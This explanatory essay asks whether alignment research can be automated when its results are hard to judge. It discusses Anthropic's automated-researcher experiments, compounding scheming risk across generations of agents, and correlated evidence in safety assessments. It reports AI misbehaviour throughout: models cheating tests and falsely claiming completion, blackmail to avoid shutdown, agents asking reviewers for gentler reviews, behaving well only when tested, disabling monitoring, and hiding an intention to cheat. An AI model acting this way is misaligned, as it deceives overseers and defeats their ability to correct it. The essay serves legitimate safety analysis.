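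The agents could have done this by learning the quirks of the benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues ran further checks. They had withheld one benchmark per failure from the agents, and models trained with the agents' top method beat the untrained ones on all ten. They then used Petri, a tool in which one AI system converses with a model to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

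The Petri result is the strongest of these checks on the small models because Chen and colleagues did not use Petri scores to select methods, whereas they had used the hidden benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to test further. They also found that when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so having several benchmarks for the same failure seems to matter a good deal.

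They also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with a harmful request, the agents closed 67 per cent of the gap, while the best human idea closed 10 per cent. Starting other agents from the human ideas gave no better results than letting them choose their own.

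The size of the agents' lead over human researchers depends on which methods are compared. Anthropic reports that for deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent. But the agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages all six ideas. Anthropic puts the agents' best method 20 per cent ahead of the best human one.

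The human researchers also had to submit their ideas without trying them. For three of the seven failures, every human idea scored zero. An idea could score zero by failing on a single benchmark or by making the model clearly worse at something like mathematics. Anyone who had run the experiment once and seen a zero would have changed something. Chen and colleagues say this is why they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

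They add that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would still be about 8 points too high. Noise of that size couldn't explain the lead on jailbreaks, but it could account for more than half of the lead on sycophancy, where the agents closed 26 per cent of the gap and the best human idea closed 12 per cent.

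In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This tests more realistically whether AI can help align a stronger successor. But Petri was now the score the agent was trying to raise, so it could no longer serve as an independent check.

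Chen and colleagues made their claims more cautious when they revised the paper. They had originally claimed in the title that automated researchers could "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, and in the text that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decided whether a fix worked. In the revised text, they say that evaluations chosen in advance decide this. That is more accurate, because people chose the benchmarks and AI judges mark some of the answers.

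Chen and colleagues also accept that the results may not extend to open-ended research. The benchmarks are proxies for how a model behaves in use, and they didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, so agents would have no score to improve.

### When nobody holds the labels

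Anthropic chose weak-to-strong training for the April study partly because it hoped better methods would carry over to fuzzy tasks, such as planning a research project. People would label research plans as well as they could, and a strong model would learn from those flawed labels to judge plans better than the people did. The model could then grade the work of other agents.

The April results offer some support for this. The agents raised the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 on a fairly fuzzy task, deciding which of two chatbot answers is better. But the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 also used people's preferences between chatbot answers, and it found no clear gain. If a method doesn't carry over from a small model to a large one on much the same task, it may not carry over to judging research.

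Even if it did, nobody could calculate the PGR to find out, because that requires the correct labels. Without those labels, researchers can see only how often the student agrees with its teacher. Suppose the teacher is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 80 per cent. The student might be right on 90 per cent, having corrected many of the teacher's mistakes, or on only 70 per cent, having kept most of them and added more of its own.

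The teacher's systematic mistakes are a particular worry. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found mathematically that a student with suitable earlier training first improves on its teacher, then stops at a limit set by the teacher's bias. People's judgement is biased by definition on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, so the method may stall where it would be most useful.

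Jan Leike, who helped write both the 2023 paper and the technical account of the April study, reported in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. He says its research on scalable oversight, which uses AI help to let people judge work they couldn't judge alone, had focused on these tasks for much of 2025. He isn't sure why it achieved so little, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has labels don't benefit from reasoning. Many oversight methods have models criticise an answer or argue about it, and those methods can't help if more reasoning doesn't improve the verdict.

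If he is right, the lack of progress is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems. They might work well on fuzzy tasks where careful thought does help, such as finding the weak step in a long argument about AI safety. But those may be the tasks that nobody has labels for.

Leike doesn't think this rules out automated alignment research, because researchers have found ways to score many parts of it. PGR measures progress on weak-to-strong training, and automated audits such as Petri measure how well companies align the models they release. For other work, he suggests writing a detailed marking scheme, letting agents optimise against it, and revising it until it is hard to exploit. This could turn much fuzzy work into something like the August study, but someone would still have to do the original fuzzy task of judging whether work that scored well was good.

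### Two substitutes for ground truth

Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that AI-written research will contain errors nobody detects, describe the same difficulty with training. Suppose developers want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which is easy to mark, and hope that the skill carries over. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn to predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments. To find out, the developers would have to judge its experiments, which they couldn't do in the first place.

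Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying such problems with two kinds of task that resemble hard-to-supervise research but have known answers. One kind is easy for experts to judge but not for non-experts, as in sandwiching. For example, a biologist might use an AI assistant to review papers on language models, and machine-learning researchers would then check the verdicts. This would show whether the assistant helps people judge work beyond their own knowledge.

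Scoring against expert judgments would not show how well anyone does when the experts are wrong too. Machine-learning researchers themselves lack confident labels for whether the invented probe detects deception or something that accompanies it. Experts may also disagree, as they sometimes did even on the confident preferences Baig and colleagues used to grade AI judges. Leaving out the less certain cases makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes many of the decisions a research manager would most like help with.

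The other substitute is research finished too recently to be in a model's training data. Experimenters could give an agent the notes, code and early results of a project and compare its next steps with what the human researchers did. They could also test whether non-experts with AI help reach the known result when given the same problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that using older, weaker models would make more research available for these tests, because more has finished since those models' training data ended.

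This approach tests real research decisions and doesn't depend on an expert's opinion of a proposal. But a finished project has an answer because somebody found a way to get one, so the collection will include few problems that people abandoned or can't safely test. The accepted answer may also be wrong. A test based on the physics of 1880 would have marked belief in the luminiferous aether as correct. The importance of a recent result may not be clear for decades, as happened with Zachary's study of a small social group.

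Success on both kinds of task would still be evidence that an oversight method works. Bowman and colleagues describe the aim of sandwiching as finding a method that people can trust to work the first time, before any expert has checked the outcome. If a method succeeded at the first attempt on all of 20 varied tasks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because a method that fails that often would pass all 20 about one time in twenty. Even that estimate applies only to tasks like those in the test, all of which had answers that somebody already knew.

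## Can alignment research be automated if its results cannot be reliably judged?

Experiments with hidden answers are practice for alignment research whose answers nobody knows yet. Under the most discussed plan for aligning a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), people would build an AI system about as good at alignment research as they are, check its work, and let it help align its more capable successors. People would then not have to work out how to align a superintelligence from scratch.

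Carlsmith calls such a system an "alignment MVP", borrowing Leike's use of the business term "minimum viable product". He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build a safe system with more modest abilities.

### Where the plan needs a judge

Bowkis and colleagues describe a version of the plan in which each agent in a series helps to align the next. Every step depends on somebody's judgement:

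| Step | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|
| Build an agent that can do experimental alignment research | Is its research any good? |
| Confirm that the agent isn't scheming | Would the tests have caught a schemer? |
| Have copies of the agent work with people on aligning the next one | Which directions are worth pursuing, and which results hold up? |
| Combine the results into an estimate of the next agent's safety | How strong is the evidence as a whole? |
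| Deploy the next agent and repeat, leaving more of the work to agents | When are agents better than people at the whole job, including the judging? |

Bowkis and colleagues call the combined estimate an overall safety assessment, and they want it to be calibrated. If many assessments each put the risk of scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal) at 1 per cent, about one in a hundred of the assessed agents should turn out to be scheming. When the next agent will also do alignment research, the assessment has to cover whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the agent after it.

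At first, people would set the research directions and decide what the results imply. Later, agents would invent their own research methods and measures of success and write more of the safety assessments, while people reviewed the work more as a funding body would. Carlsmith's version doesn't require people to give up all control, since they could keep reading the research as it proceeds and step in only when they find a problem.

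Because each agent helps vouch for the next, small risks add up. If every approved agent had a 5 per cent chance of being a schemer, independently of the others, the chance of at least one schemer in ten generations would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

### How mistakes could survive review

Bowkis and colleagues examine how automated alignment research could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even when the agents are honest and the people are careful. They set aside the cases where a scheming agent sabotages the research or where nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case, the developers would at least know they had failed.

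The argument starts from the premise that developers can't safely measure a powerful system's alignment directly, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes, and experiments on small models deliberately trained to misbehave. This premise is hard to dispute for a sufficiently capable system.

Bowkis and colleagues also claim that people are systematically bad at deciding what such proxies imply. They point out that physicists have made many errors of judgement but usually corrected them, because their hypotheses were easy to test. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, have done less well. Bowkis and colleagues write that at any given moment, most alignment research could be right or most of it could be wrong, and researchers might not be able to tell which. These examples show that a field can be in this position, but they don't show how likely it is for alignment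 research.

They then give five reasons to expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than errors in human research. One is that developers train agents on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80, and training removes 70 of those 80. The papers now contain 30 errors, and reviewers catch only 10 of them, or a third. The research has improved, but the 20 hidden errors remain. Training would make things worse than before only if it also created new hidden errors, which could happen if agents learned that a persuasive write-up gets as much approval as a correct one.

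Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see what it is for. A reviewer might catch that mistake. But models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could also recognise a test from clues in places where no reviewer would look.

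Automated alignment research is also hard to judge because agents may use arguments that people can't follow, copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, and agents will write so much that reviewers have to hurry. The volume also makes it harder to see which results depend on one another. If agents also design the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect all later work that tries to score well on it.

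Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations from spring 2026 as evidence that models already mislead people about difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of trials. These figures show that models sometimes mislead people, but they include only the cases that somebody caught, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

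The last premise is that developers can't rely on trial and error, since a single mistaken assessment could lead them to release a dangerous system. Agents would have to make the difficult judgements well the first time. More human feedback wouldn't teach them to do this, because human approval doesn't show that an answer is correct. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, or use AI to help improve the judging, for example by breaking a hard question into easier ones. But one of those questions might still require judgement, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about the next agent, and somebody would also have to combine the answers.

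### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine agents writing ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten papers might rely on the same theory of how models behave, which would make them less reassuring than ten separate pieces of evidence. Their example is the persona selection model, roughly the idea that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. They don't quantify the problem, but hypothetical numbers can illustrate how large it can be.

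Suppose developers initially think an agent is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each paper reports one test, which has an 80 per cent chance of a favourable result if the agent is safe and a 40 per cent chance if it is dangerous. Each favourable result therefore doubles the odds that the agent is safe. If the tests are independent, ten favourable results raise those odds to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, leaving about a 0.1 per cent chance that the agent is dangerous.

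Now suppose that all ten tests rely on an assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, the tests can't distinguish safe agents from dangerous ones, and each has an 80 per cent chance of a favourable result either way. The chances of ten favourable results are then:

- if the agent is safe: 0.8¹⁰ = 10.7 per cent
- if the agent is dangerous: 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ = 1.08 per cent

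The results now favour safety by only about ten to one. The remaining risk is 1.08 / (10.7 + 1.08), or about 9 per cent, which is more than ninety times the risk when the tests are independent.

| Favourable papers | Risk if the tests are independent | Risk if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

Doubling the number of papers from ten to twenty barely changes the risk. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false, in which case another favourable result is uninformative.

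Testing the assumption would help far more. If researchers could reduce the chance that it is false from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the original ten papers would leave a risk of 1.1 per cent. Using more than one assumption would also help. If five papers relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 10 per cent chance of being false, the risk would be 1.6 per cent.

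Both remedies require someone to know what the assumptions are. A shared technique for examining a model's internal activity is easy to notice, but other connections between papers are harder to find, and comparing papers two at a time can miss them. For example, when someone tosses two fair coins, the first result, the second result, and whether they match are three facts. Any two of them are independent, yet any two determine the third.

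Connections between results can also appear suddenly. Several papers might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training, and if the next agent learns to do that, their conclusions all fail together. Similarly, banks had estimated how often mortgages would default together using data from years when house prices were rising, and those estimates failed in 2008 as prices fell across the United States.

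Bowkis and colleagues think it could help to draw networks showing which claims depend on which, as engineers sometimes do when assessing the safety of other systems. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new pieces of work, and scoring these by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have much less to read, but if the original conclusions shared a mistake, the best-scoring summary would preserve it.

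### Feedback that arrives too late

Research on making AI more capable also involves vague judgements, but developers can usually find out whether those judgements were right. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin gives the example of training an AI system to make money. Developers could reward it for increasing the value of a pretend trading account, a real trading account, or a whole company by any legal means. Each successive goal is closer to what the developers want but exposes them to more financial and legal risk. Even with the riskiest goal, an irresponsible company could probably try several times.

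Medical researchers face a harsher version of this choice. They can safely test a drug on cells in a dish, but the results may not show how it affects a patient. Testing it on a patient is much more informative but could kill them.

The most direct test of alignment would be to deploy a superintelligence that might be misaligned and see whether it caused a catastrophe. If it did, nobody could learn from the result and try again. The safe alternatives, such as rewarding research that looks good to human reviewers, may not measure what matters. Griffin claims only that developers can usually get feedback on AI capabilities safely, not that making AI more capable is safe.

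This difference also affects speed. If AI greatly speeds up work on capabilities but not on alignment, alignment could fall too far behind even if the problem is solvable. Griffin thinks much depends on how far lessons from today's models apply to superhuman ones, and on whether capabilities grow gradually or in jumps. With gradual growth, each new agent would be only slightly more capable than the ones people had already tested.

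### Reading the work of an equal

Many alignment failures are safe to observe, and developers have made progress on those. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls being nervous enough about alignment in early 2025 to write a memo inside Anthropic. Some models were cheating on coding tests and lying, and most of the models he lists would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He now says the memo "didn't age well". Anthropic's November 2025 model did much better in the company's automated audits than its models from May, and simple additions to the training data had reduced one serious kind of misbehaviour to almost nothing.

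Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He proposes to put off that problem, since people need only build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they have good reason to trust. They could still understand its work, because alignment research is their own field. If people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, so could a system at their level.

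This is a good answer to the worry about arguments that people can't follow, at least for the first automated researchers, but a weaker answer to the worry about mistakes that people overlook. The NeurIPS committees could follow every paper they judged, yet each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A system that matches experts overall may also be far better than they are at some parts of the work, so people might be unable to follow parts of its research.

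Leike also points out that researchers can already score much alignment work automatically. Where a project depends on research taste, he suggests letting models try many things, keeping the interesting results and having models replicate them many times. Taste takes up only a small part of his team's research time, so automating the engineering would help a great deal even if models never developed taste. That seems right, although a quick decision can still matter a lot. For example, a researcher could wrongly decide in five minutes that a probe's results apply to a much stronger model.

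Trying many ideas worked in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment because a program could check which of them had succeeded. Replication can only partly replace such a check. If agents repeated the invented probe experiment a hundred times and got about 95 per cent each time, the result would be unlikely to be luck. But if the researchers confused lying on instruction with deception when they labelled the data, all hundred replications would contain the same mistake.

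Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, made a broader version of this objection in a comment on Leike's essay. He argues that science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, even though individual scientists often judge badly. The field would lose that protection if one model, or a few closely related ones, did most alignment research. People could not solve the problem by checking only the parts that require judgement, because every part requires it. For example, an agent writing code for an experiment makes dozens of small choices, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention.

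Developers could restore some variety by using models from competing companies. When Zhao and colleagues had AI models review conference papers, some pairs from different developers agreed very little. But such disagreement helps only if somebody can tell which model is right, and models trained on much of the same text may still share mistakes. Human alignment researchers aren't fully independent either, since they read the same papers and often work for the same few organisations.

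### Work that looks finished

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt writes that in his experience, AI agents working on large or hard-to-check tasks often skip the difficult parts, play down problems and report that they have finished. When he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A, Claude often left out substantial parts without mentioning it. If he asked such an agent directly whether it had done everything, it would typically admit at once that it hadn't.

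Having another copy of the model review the work helped with simple cases. But write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer that an agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. When agents chose the instructions for their own reviewers, they sometimes asked for gentler reviews. Runs in which agents cheated tended to achieve less but look better, so the reviewer's score could be a surprisingly poor measure of real progress.

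Leike suggests running many attempts and keeping the best, but the most impressive attempts may be the ones in which the AI cheated.

Greenblatt's evidence is limited. It comes mostly from his own use of two models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which are no longer Anthropic's best. He gives agents unusually hard tasks, and he suspects their behaviour comes from bad habits learned in training rather than a plan to deceive. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, no program can check the answer, and judging may not be much easier than doing the work. Leike's plan most needs a reliable judge for these tasks.

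### How much of the work resembles ordinary science

Carlsmith thinks the first automated alignment researchers can be built mainly through the kind of experiments people already run. He thinks this research has some advantages over biology or physics, because researchers can inspect and alter any part of a model and test ideas at computer speed. For example, one team trained models to write insecure code and found that they became misaligned in other ways too. Other teams can repeat that experiment and test competing explanations. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that no major theoretical advance is needed first, or at least none that couldn't be tested.

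One reader objected that experimental science depends on theoretical insight more than this suggests. The reader had looked up how long neurons take to reabsorb the chemicals they use as signals and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Both measurements would probably replicate. According to the reader, one method measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between neurons, and researchers wrongly assumed it had been reabsorbed by then. More data wouldn't have revealed the mistake unless somebody had questioned what the experiment measured. Deception probes raise a similar doubt, since they may not measure what researchers assume they do.

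Carlsmith agreed that someone has to think of the explanation, but said that once they have, experiments can test it. The reader replied that people still couldn't check an AI system's claim that nothing is missing. A safety assessment relies on many such claims.

Carlsmith also expects companies to work on evaluation, because they want AI to design products, plan business strategy and look for cancer treatments, all of which are hard to judge. Better methods for judging biology might work for alignment too. But he adds that a mistake in a business plan usually does less harm than a mistake in a safety assessment, and that companies may automate AI research long before biology, so the better methods could come too late. Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to fix the problems that are easy to notice and measure, but is somewhat sceptical that it will be enough to fix the rest.

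Carlsmith agrees more with Bowkis and colleagues about the final step of the plan than about the earlier ones. He accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, but he hopes this won't require much new theory. In the ten-paper example, however, the developers could underestimate the risk ninetyfold when they combined the results, even if every experiment was well conducted and easy to judge.

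### Judging the researcher as well as the research

People can judge research partly by what they know about whoever produced it. Carlsmith compares the problem to a detective listening to Bob's alibi. The detective believes the detailed, consistent story partly because Bob probably couldn't invent one that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's code review may catch innocent bugs but miss ones that an employee deliberately hid. The review can still be good enough if the manager has other reasons to think the employee isn't hiding any.

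Developers could gather this sort of evidence about an AI researcher in several ways. If they can mark physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, they could train the system on the easiest level and test it on the next, which would give some indication of how it will do on problems they can't mark. They could also train it to imitate a trusted human researcher, or examine its internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do.

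A scheming agent could defeat much of this by behaving well whenever it suspected a test. But Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents aren't scheming, and Carlsmith thinks studies of behaviour could be extremely informative in that case. If he is right, developers would have more evidence than the research papers alone.

Knowing that a researcher is honest doesn't show that the research is correct. Reading the minds of the physicists who believed in the luminiferous aether would have confirmed that they were sincere, but it wouldn't have revealed their mistake. Tests on easier problems can reveal incompetence as well as dishonesty, but they become less informative as the real task grows less like the tests.

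Carlsmith's most ambitious reply is that AI could improve the judging. If agents can do experimental alignment research well, they can run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods, including those meant for theoretical work. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether a method helps people find them. They could withhold recent results in string theory and see whether physicists from other fields can reach them with AI help. They could also build a simulated society, have AI systems forecast its future, and then run the simulation to check the forecasts.

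This would produce far more evidence about oversight than human researchers could gather alone, and the agents wouldn't need to be good at philosophy at the start. But the evidence would come from problems with known answers, and Carlsmith doubts that every gap in expertise can be bridged. He doesn't think a large team of ordinary online workers could assess new work in string theory, however cleverly the task is divided and however many AI debates they hear. He has more hope for experts judging AI researchers at roughly their own level, which is all the first stage of the plan requires.

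### What developers can automate now

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments avoided much of this difficulty by choosing alignment failures that already had benchmarks. In the announcement, Chen and colleagues called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" and said existing tools measure common failures. An agent can learn to make a model score as less sycophantic on a set of tests even if no one knows how to show that the model is aligned.

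Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, suggests keeping track of such differences. He separates designing and running experiments from working out what alignment is and how to measure it, and from making particular systems more aligned. Choosing a benchmark usually seems like part of running an experiment, and is often the hardest part. But he groups it with the theoretical work of defining and measuring alignment, because he can easily imagine AI automating the rest of experimental research without it. On this view, Anthropic's agents automated a good deal of alignment work, while people still did the part that is hardest to judge.

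Some researchers have concluded that the field needs methods that justify more confidence. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a start-up working on alignment theory, founded a non-profit called Sequent because "alignment is not on track". Bowkis and Pfau also work at the institute, and Griffin wrote his note for its alignment team and contributed to Bowkis's paper. The agreement among these three is therefore weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

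Another reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that people would trust AI-written research less. One reader of their paper expected people to notice that much of this research was poor without knowing which parts, so it would change their minds only a little. A million AI-written papers might then influence them no more than a few thousand human-written ones. In that case, automating alignment research would mostly waste effort, and false confidence would be less of a danger.

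Applying the discount to each paper separately does not protect a reader against a large number of papers that share an assumption. Suppose a cautious reader of the ten papers lets each one multiply the odds of safety by 1.25 instead of 2. The reader would put the remaining risk at about 10 per cent, close to the correct 9 per cent. But if agents then wrote another 20 favourable papers that relied on the same assumption, the reader's estimate would fall to about 0.1 per cent, while the correct figure would still be 9 per cent. The reader has to limit how much all the papers together can count, which again requires knowing what they have in common.

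Automated research could still be valuable to developers who don't trust it to show that a system is safe. If an agent found a situation in which a model tried to disable its own monitoring, it could give people instructions for reproducing the test themselves. Carlsmith thinks such evidence could help persuade developers to slow down, even if no amount of automated research could solve the alignment problem.

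Developers might respond to such a discovery by training the model until the bad behaviour stops, then consider the problem solved. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model stopped writing down the intention but went on cheating.
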